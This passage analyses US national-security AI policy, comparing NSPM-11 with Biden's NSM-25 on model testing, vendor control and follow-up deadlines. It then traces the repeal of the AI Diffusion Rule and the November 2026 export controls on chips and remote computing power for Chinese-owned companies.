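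EPIC's account leaves out section 3(c), which orders a new policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue it. The policy had to be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with M-25-21, OMB's rules under Trump for AI in the rest of the government. Those rules direct agencies to adopt "minimum risk management practices" for "high-impact AI", the same terms that Biden's framework used, so the new policy could restore much of that framework. But the phrase "to the extent appropriate" also lets the drafters leave most of it out, and Trump abolished the old safeguards before the new ones existed.

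EPIC also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. A memorandum cannot override the law, so the wording cannot remove those rights, and the ban on unlawful surveillance is not limited to citizens. The wording could still influence how officials use their legal discretion in cases involving noncitizens.

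### Who tests frontier models

Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's approach, which sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, with that of NSPM-11, which "brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract".

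The texts support only part of this claim. Under NSM-25, the AI Safety Institute tested unreleased models for dangers to the public, but agencies already did their own evaluations of the systems they planned to use. Trump strengthened this in-house testing by asking the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods, planning a test range, and telling agencies to write control over the systems into contracts.

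NSPM-11 dropped testing on the public's behalf instead of moving it elsewhere. It does not mention NIST, CAISI or the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary received NSM-25 but is not among the 15 officials to whom Trump addressed its replacement. CAISI could continue under Lutnick's instructions and its agreements with companies, but it lost its presidential mandate, including its annual report to the president, and other agencies no longer had to send it their test results.

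The executive order of 2 June had already given the NSA a role in cyber testing. Nothing similar replaces the Energy Department's duty to test models for nuclear risks, or the planned classified tests on chemical and biological weapons. The public text does not require those tests, but they may continue, since the agencies have other powers to run them and the annex is secret.

### Control over vendors

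The most distinctive part of NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule applies to anything a company is able to do, even if it has never threatened to do it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can normally switch it off or replace it with a new version, so an agency might have to run its own copy of the model to comply.

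Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans prompted the clause. Claude was the first commercial language model the government allowed on classified networks. During contract talks in February 2026, Anthropic insisted on ruling out both uses, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and Anthropic sued. "There's absolutely no question whatsoever, this comes from the Anthropic dispute," said Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

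Nguyen distinguishes between who controls a system in use and what the government may do with it. NSPM-11 gives the government control. On permitted uses, Trump banned unlawful surveillance and put off the rules on weapons, so the two sides could still disagree about what is lawful and who decides. Biden's framework would not have settled the argument either, because it did not ban mass surveillance as such and left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive.

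Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Trump did not define "a pattern of conduct", so agency heads have wide discretion. They can grant exceptions of up to a year for pressing needs, and must personally report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense gives the NSA's use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a case where an exception would apply.

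The effect of all this depends on the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement at George Washington University, said the administration would have to negotiate the new terms company by company. She was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring also expects agencies to turn the four headings into contract requirements. Shanahan thought that if the government lost in court, it might cite NSPM-11 to cancel Anthropic's contracts again. Tillipman thought that was unlikely to work. The case was still in federal court in September, when Klare wrote about it.

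In its fact sheet for the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House claimed that NSM-25 had "fostered dangerous single-vendor dependencies". The government did depend on Claude, but the text of NSM-25 does not support this claim. Biden had asked for purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. The recommendations were due in May 2025, so if nobody acted on them, Trump's officials were at fault. They had begun to fix the problem before NSPM-11 by signing agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026 to use their systems on classified networks.

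### The case for continuity

Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11, apart from its rhetoric. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either. The rest of the memorandum mostly supports their view, at least on what the agencies are supposed to achieve.

Government protection for AI companies has grown, as Shaw predicted. Biden told intelligence agencies to study foreign threats to the industry and allowed government help where necessary. Trump told the agencies to offer that help, including threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, staff vetting and better security for data centres. They must also help companies resist "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.

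Trump kept the parts of Biden's memorandum on computing and hiring that directly serve the security agencies. NSPM-11 gives agencies a plan for secure computing facilities but omits Biden's provision on computing power for university researchers. A reserve of outside experts will help the government when needed, and staff will get a common training course, but Biden's effort to bring in foreign AI specialists was dropped.

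The two memoranda differ most on foreign policy. NSM-25 required the State Department to promote international norms. NSPM-11 requires it to share intelligence with allies about threats from foreign AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness, which could include other countries' AI regulations.

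Horowitz limited his claim to policy that affects national security agencies, which leaves out visas, universities and the AISI. He is right about the aims of that policy, but the safeguards are a large exception. He himself doubted whether the administration would honour the memorandum's language on accountability, and wrote that it had spent eighteen months acting as if executive power "has no constraints".

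Klare found NSPM-11 more cautious than Trump's hands-off policy of 2025, because it requires testing and bans unlawful surveillance. It is looser than NSM-25 on both. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed NSPM-11 on behalf of ARI, one of the groups that had asked Congress to put the AISI into law.

### The follow-up documents

Like Biden, Trump left most of the detail to later documents. Eleven had deadlines.

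| Due | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Sep 2026 | Defense Department | Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 3 Sep 2026 | Committee on National Security Systems and budget office | Policy on governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 Sep 2026 | Not stated | Classified annex |
| 3 Sep 2026 | White House science adviser and budget office | Plan for computing power |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Faster purchasing from several vendors |
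| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense and Energy departments, intelligence director, NSA | Security partnerships with AI companies |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense and Energy departments, intelligence director, NSA | Start of shared data and models |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | First steps toward the reserve of experts |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense Department and intelligence director | Training course |
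| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense Department, intelligence director, NSA | Joint strategy on AI risk and security |
| 3 Oct 2026 | Defense Department (through the NSA) and intelligence director | Standard testing methods |

No update of Directive 3000.09 appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It is unclear how many of the other tasks the agencies have finished. The annex is secret, and White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before publication. The governance policy matters most for EPIC's complaint, because it will determine which of Biden's safeguards return.

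The weapons directive has attracted the most attention. The current version, from January 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it fielded weapons sooner, shortened their testing or reduced the role of commanders' and operators' judgement. In the letter, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote that the existing procedures ensure that a weapon works as intended, operates within geographical limits, can be stopped and resists tampering, and that weakening them could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

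Horowitz said the department had already announced an update to the 2023 directive, which he thought sensible because the technology had changed so much since then. Shanahan considered 90 days enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline because it is attempting something larger, or the delay may be an ordinary one, like the one that held up NSM-25 in 2024. The 2023 directive applies until a new version takes effect.

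## The Diffusion Rule from non-enforcement to formal repeal

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS promised to repeal the rule formally and write a replacement. The repeal took another 555 days, and the rule stayed in the regulations until then. This caused trouble because Biden's officials had used the rule to rewrite some older controls as well as to add new ones.

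### The announcement of May 2025

BIS said that the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. American companies and foreign governments had made much the same objections in January.

On the same day, BIS also issued guidance warning against letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS said it could add a foreign company to the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, for training a model for a Chinese-owned customer if the model could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It could do so even if nobody had broken an export rule. BIS was therefore already worried about rented computing power, though it did not regulate it for another eighteen months.

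BIS had promised only that it would not itself enforce the rule. The regulations still required a licence to ship an H100 to Brazil, and a company that shipped without one was relying on BIS to keep its promise. BIS could have removed the problem at any time by publishing a short repeal, since export rules are exempt from the usual notice and comment. It seems to have waited so that it could publish a replacement at the same time, and the administration had difficulty settling on one.

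### Chip deals and the opening to China

At first the administration dealt with governments one at a time. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement and went on to the United Arab Emirates, where the US and Emirati governments presented plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both countries had needed licences for such chips since 2023, so the administration could still offer them licences without the Diffusion Rule. It had less to offer Poland or Brazil, whose companies could now buy the chips without a licence.

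These allocations exceeded the Diffusion Rule's cap for most countries, which was 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) over three years, although approved data-centre operators could have gone above it. The GB300 is at least as fast as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, so 35,000 GB300s come to at least 1.26 billion. Both administrations let governments get more chips in return for promises about how they would be used, but Biden's had published most of its terms for everyone, while Trump's negotiated them case by case.

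Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under its new rule (Federal Register, 2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of roughly 15,800, about the same as the H100's, but the B200 and its successors are too fast.

An exporter applying for one of these licences has to show that:

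- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay American customers' orders;
- making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from those customers;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen remote users, including any in China, Russia, Iran or five other places that the exporter must report on;
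- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance before they leave the United States, if necessary by testing a sample from each batch.

The first three conditions mainly protect American buyers. The limit of one half rises with American sales, so it does not set a fixed ceiling on China's computing power. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could apply to ship 500,000 to China, ten times what Biden's cap would have allowed most friendly countries to each receive over three years. BIS could still refuse, and it expected only about 100 more applications a year.

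The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* pointed out in February 2026 that Beijing could approve chip imports selectively, or require companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones. Either policy would weaken the argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The institute also thought the US government had not decided what the controls were ultimately supposed to achieve.

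BIS would still normally refuse the same chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting H200s into Shanghai than to its subsidiary in Malaysia.

Meanwhile, within ten months of abandoning the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration drafted a more general replacement that would have required permits for AI chip exports worldwide. Worldwide licensing had been the most disputed part of Biden's rule. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026 without proposing it, and the old rule still had not been repealed or replaced.

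### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

The uncertainty that followed came from how Biden's officials had rearranged the regulations. On 17 November 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country, even if the buyer was elsewhere. This requirement was in a section on prohibited end users until January 2025, when the Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful class of chips, into the section containing the new worldwide licence requirement. The move made sense at the time because requiring a licence for every export removed the need for a separate rule about Chinese subsidiaries.

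Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, exporters had reason to ask whether it had also stopped enforcing the older one. Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company wanted to buy Nvidia Blackwell chips, such as the B200, from a distributor in Singapore. In 2024 the distributor would clearly have needed a licence. After May 2025, the only provision that required a licence for the sale was one BIS had said it would not enforce.

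Under the generous reading, a Chinese subsidiary would have needed a licence for the weaker class of controlled chips, which BIS had left under the 2023 provision, but not for the best ones. No one would have intended this absurd result, but the regulations and the agency's public statements, which distributors have to go by, did not clearly rule it out. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described a period of uncertainty over the rules for some advanced chips.

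An anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026 brought the problem to wider attention in Washington. Freifeld and Potkin, who saw a copy for Reuters, quote its warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened." On Sunday 31 May, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. BIS said it had suspended the new worldwide requirement only for buyers whose owners were not from China or another arms-embargoed country. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered products containing the chips, such as servers.

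BIS attributed the guidance to recent questions, which Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says came from industry. Freifeld and Potkin's sources linked the guidance to the anonymous paper. Both explanations may be right, but the weekend publication suggests that the paper made the guidance urgent.

Administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had accidentally let Chinese-owned companies buy Blackwell chips, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS publicly maintained that the requirement had applied continuously since 2023. On 2 June the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused the administration of letting the most advanced chips reach Chinese companies through outdated export rules, according to The Next Web's *Trump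 officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

BIS has the stronger legal argument. It had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this requirement was not new. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China, issued more than four months before the anonymous paper, also supports its position. In that rule, BIS wrote that it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which would make little sense if they did not need licences.

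Even so, BIS was cautious about chips already delivered. It told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips until further notice. Some of those chips might have arrived illegally if the licence requirement had been in force all along, and BIS had not ruled this out, since it pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. It may have let operators keep using the chips simply to avoid shutting down data centres whose operators had acted in good faith.

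Much less is known about how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought. One person in the chip industry told Freifeld and Potkin that the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had "very likely" been buying at scale. Neither identified a shipment. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already imposed the licence requirement on it by letter. That explanation is convincing for Nvidia's own sales, but distributors and server makers would not necessarily have concluded from a letter to Nvidia that they needed licences too.

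Tech Times also puts the alleged gap at about 18 months, which cannot be right, because the gap would then have started in November 2024, before the Diffusion Rule existed. The guidance of 31 May 2026 came 383 days, or about twelve and a half months, after the announcement on 13 May 2025, and 381 days after 15 May, when companies would have had to comply with the rule. Under BIS's reading of the law, there was no gap, though some exporters may have misunderstood their duties during that year.

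The guidance clarified the rules for Chinese subsidiaries but not for their suppliers' suppliers. McGuire pointed out that chip foundries still had no clear worldwide licence requirement to make their checks for hidden Chinese customers effective. Warren raised the same weakness in July.

### How the November rule came about

By August 2026 the administration was planning a new rule aimed at Chinese companies that rented computing power abroad. *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, in Tom's Hardware, called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" in a headline. BIS released the final text in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November.

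BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before.

The unusual arrangement followed a public dispute about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. The week before the rule came out, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

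Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Commerce had therefore not ignored the company, but these dates do not address Bessent's complaint about restrictions.

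Trump's officials, like Biden's, chose an interim final rule. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule is 132 pages long and notes that agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Trade groups had complained about the same procedure in January 2025, though BIS gave companies four months to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Most of the new rule applied immediately, but companies had 30 days to complete some shipments already on the way, and data centres with existing Chinese-owned customers had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain licences.

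### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement, along with the national caps and most of the exceptions that made up the three-tier system. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed the control on model weights. AI developers no longer need a licence under that control to store their best closed models' weights in foreign data centres, however much computation was used to train the models.

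Two parts of the Diffusion Rule survived. One is an exception that lets companies send controlled chips and related technology without a licence to be used in manufacturing abroad. It probably became more useful in November, because Malaysia and Singapore, which have large chip-packaging industries, now need licences for finished chips.

The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, the basis for controlling AI chips made abroad. BIS could hardly have kept its new controls without it, since most advanced chips bound for Southeast Asia never pass through the United States. Biden's officials had widened the rule's reach to ration chips to most of the world, and Trump's officials kept it for a narrower purpose.

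### Licences for five countries

The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the pre-2025 licensing list. All five had been in the middle group under Biden's Diffusion Rule, where a company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an article for investors, described the exemption for companies with American parents as a carve-out for the large American cloud companies. The exemption requires monthly reports from the exporter, but it is more favourable to them than the Diffusion Rule, which would have stopped them from putting more than 7% of their computing power in any one of these countries. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

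The exemption is based on the idea that American companies are less likely to divert chips. It does little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips without moving them, so BIS added a second control.

### The limit on remote computing

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This applies to data centres anywhere, including in allied countries. An operator that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case rather than refusing them by default.

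The threshold is 12 million TPP. Dividing it by the TPP of each chip gives the number a data centre can provide before it needs a licence:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Number within 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,824 | 758 |
| Fastest chip eligible for case-by-case review in China | just under 21,000 | 571 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |

This is a low limit for a control aimed at advanced AI. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's control on model weights. They could perform a tenth of that in just over a year. The limit therefore covers many clusters that could not train a leading model in a reasonable time but could train smaller models or run existing ones for customers. BIS meant to include both uses.

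Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between two buildings, because BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as one system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, though it would have trouble using them all to train one large model. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

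BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it did not think they posed the same threat. Some of the largest Chinese technology companies need a great deal of computing power for these systems, so the exemption could let data centres keep a lot of business. It also means that operators have to know what their customers are running, which is harder to check than who owns those customers.

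The remote-access rule has a less secure legal basis than the controls on shipments. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such access, but the bill had not become law when the rule came out. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) attributes the bill partly to a perceived gap in BIS's authority.

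BIS got around the problem by controlling the chips instead of the rental. It has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods, and in this case it forbids using them to serve certain customers. This works well for new shipments but is harder to apply to a data centre that bought its chips lawfully and has not moved them since. BIS told operators already serving Chinese-owned customers to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to cut off supplies than an accusation of breaking the law.

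Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "significant but contestable" and suggests that companies might challenge them in their comments. An operator could point out that BIS had advised for years that its rules did not cover renting computing power, though BIS had warned in May 2025 that training Chinese models could have consequences.

### How far the new controls resemble the old

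The administration presents the remote-computing control as a "logical extension" of existing restrictions on Chinese-owned companies. In this view, the control is unrelated to the Diffusion Rule, whose repeal was only a formality. BIS also says it wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new rule on similar grounds, saying in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed loopholes China had used "for years".

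Morrison Foerster argues that BIS has been expanding its controls on China's access to computing power "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In this view, the Diffusion Rule was one step, its non-enforcement was a partial retreat, and the November rule was another step.

| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | Required worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders | Required for the pre-2025 countries and five more |
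| Limits on a country's total | Caps for the middle group | No national caps |
| American cloud companies | Percentage limits outside allied countries | Exempt from the five-country licences, with reporting |
| Renting to Chinese-owned customers | Restrictions on training powerful models | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
| Model weights | Licence needed for the most powerful closed models | No control |
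| Foreign-made AI chips | Covered worldwide | Covered worldwide |

Both rules aim to stop Chinese companies from getting in third countries what they cannot buy at home. Both use licences for countries that are not adversaries, tests of ultimate ownership, and American jurisdiction over chips made abroad. The November rule is stricter on rented computing power because it applies to much smaller clusters, and applies whether or not the customer is training a powerful model.

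But Biden's officials also wanted to keep the largest clusters and the most capable models in the United States and allied countries, even if no Chinese company was involved. Trump's officials dropped this aim, so the "cut-down" label from August is fair about the methods but misleading about the purpose. Under the Diffusion Rule, the Warsaw cloud company would have had to seek a special status, and perhaps a deal between governments, to buy 100,000 H100s. It can now order them without a licence, as long as it does not rent too many to Chinese-owned customers. Most objections from American companies and European governments were to this part of the rule.

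The difference could narrow if Lutnick uses his power to add countries to the list of five, since more countries in Biden's middle group would then need licences again. But each addition would be a separate decision about smuggling, and none would restore a limit on how much computing power a friendly country may have.
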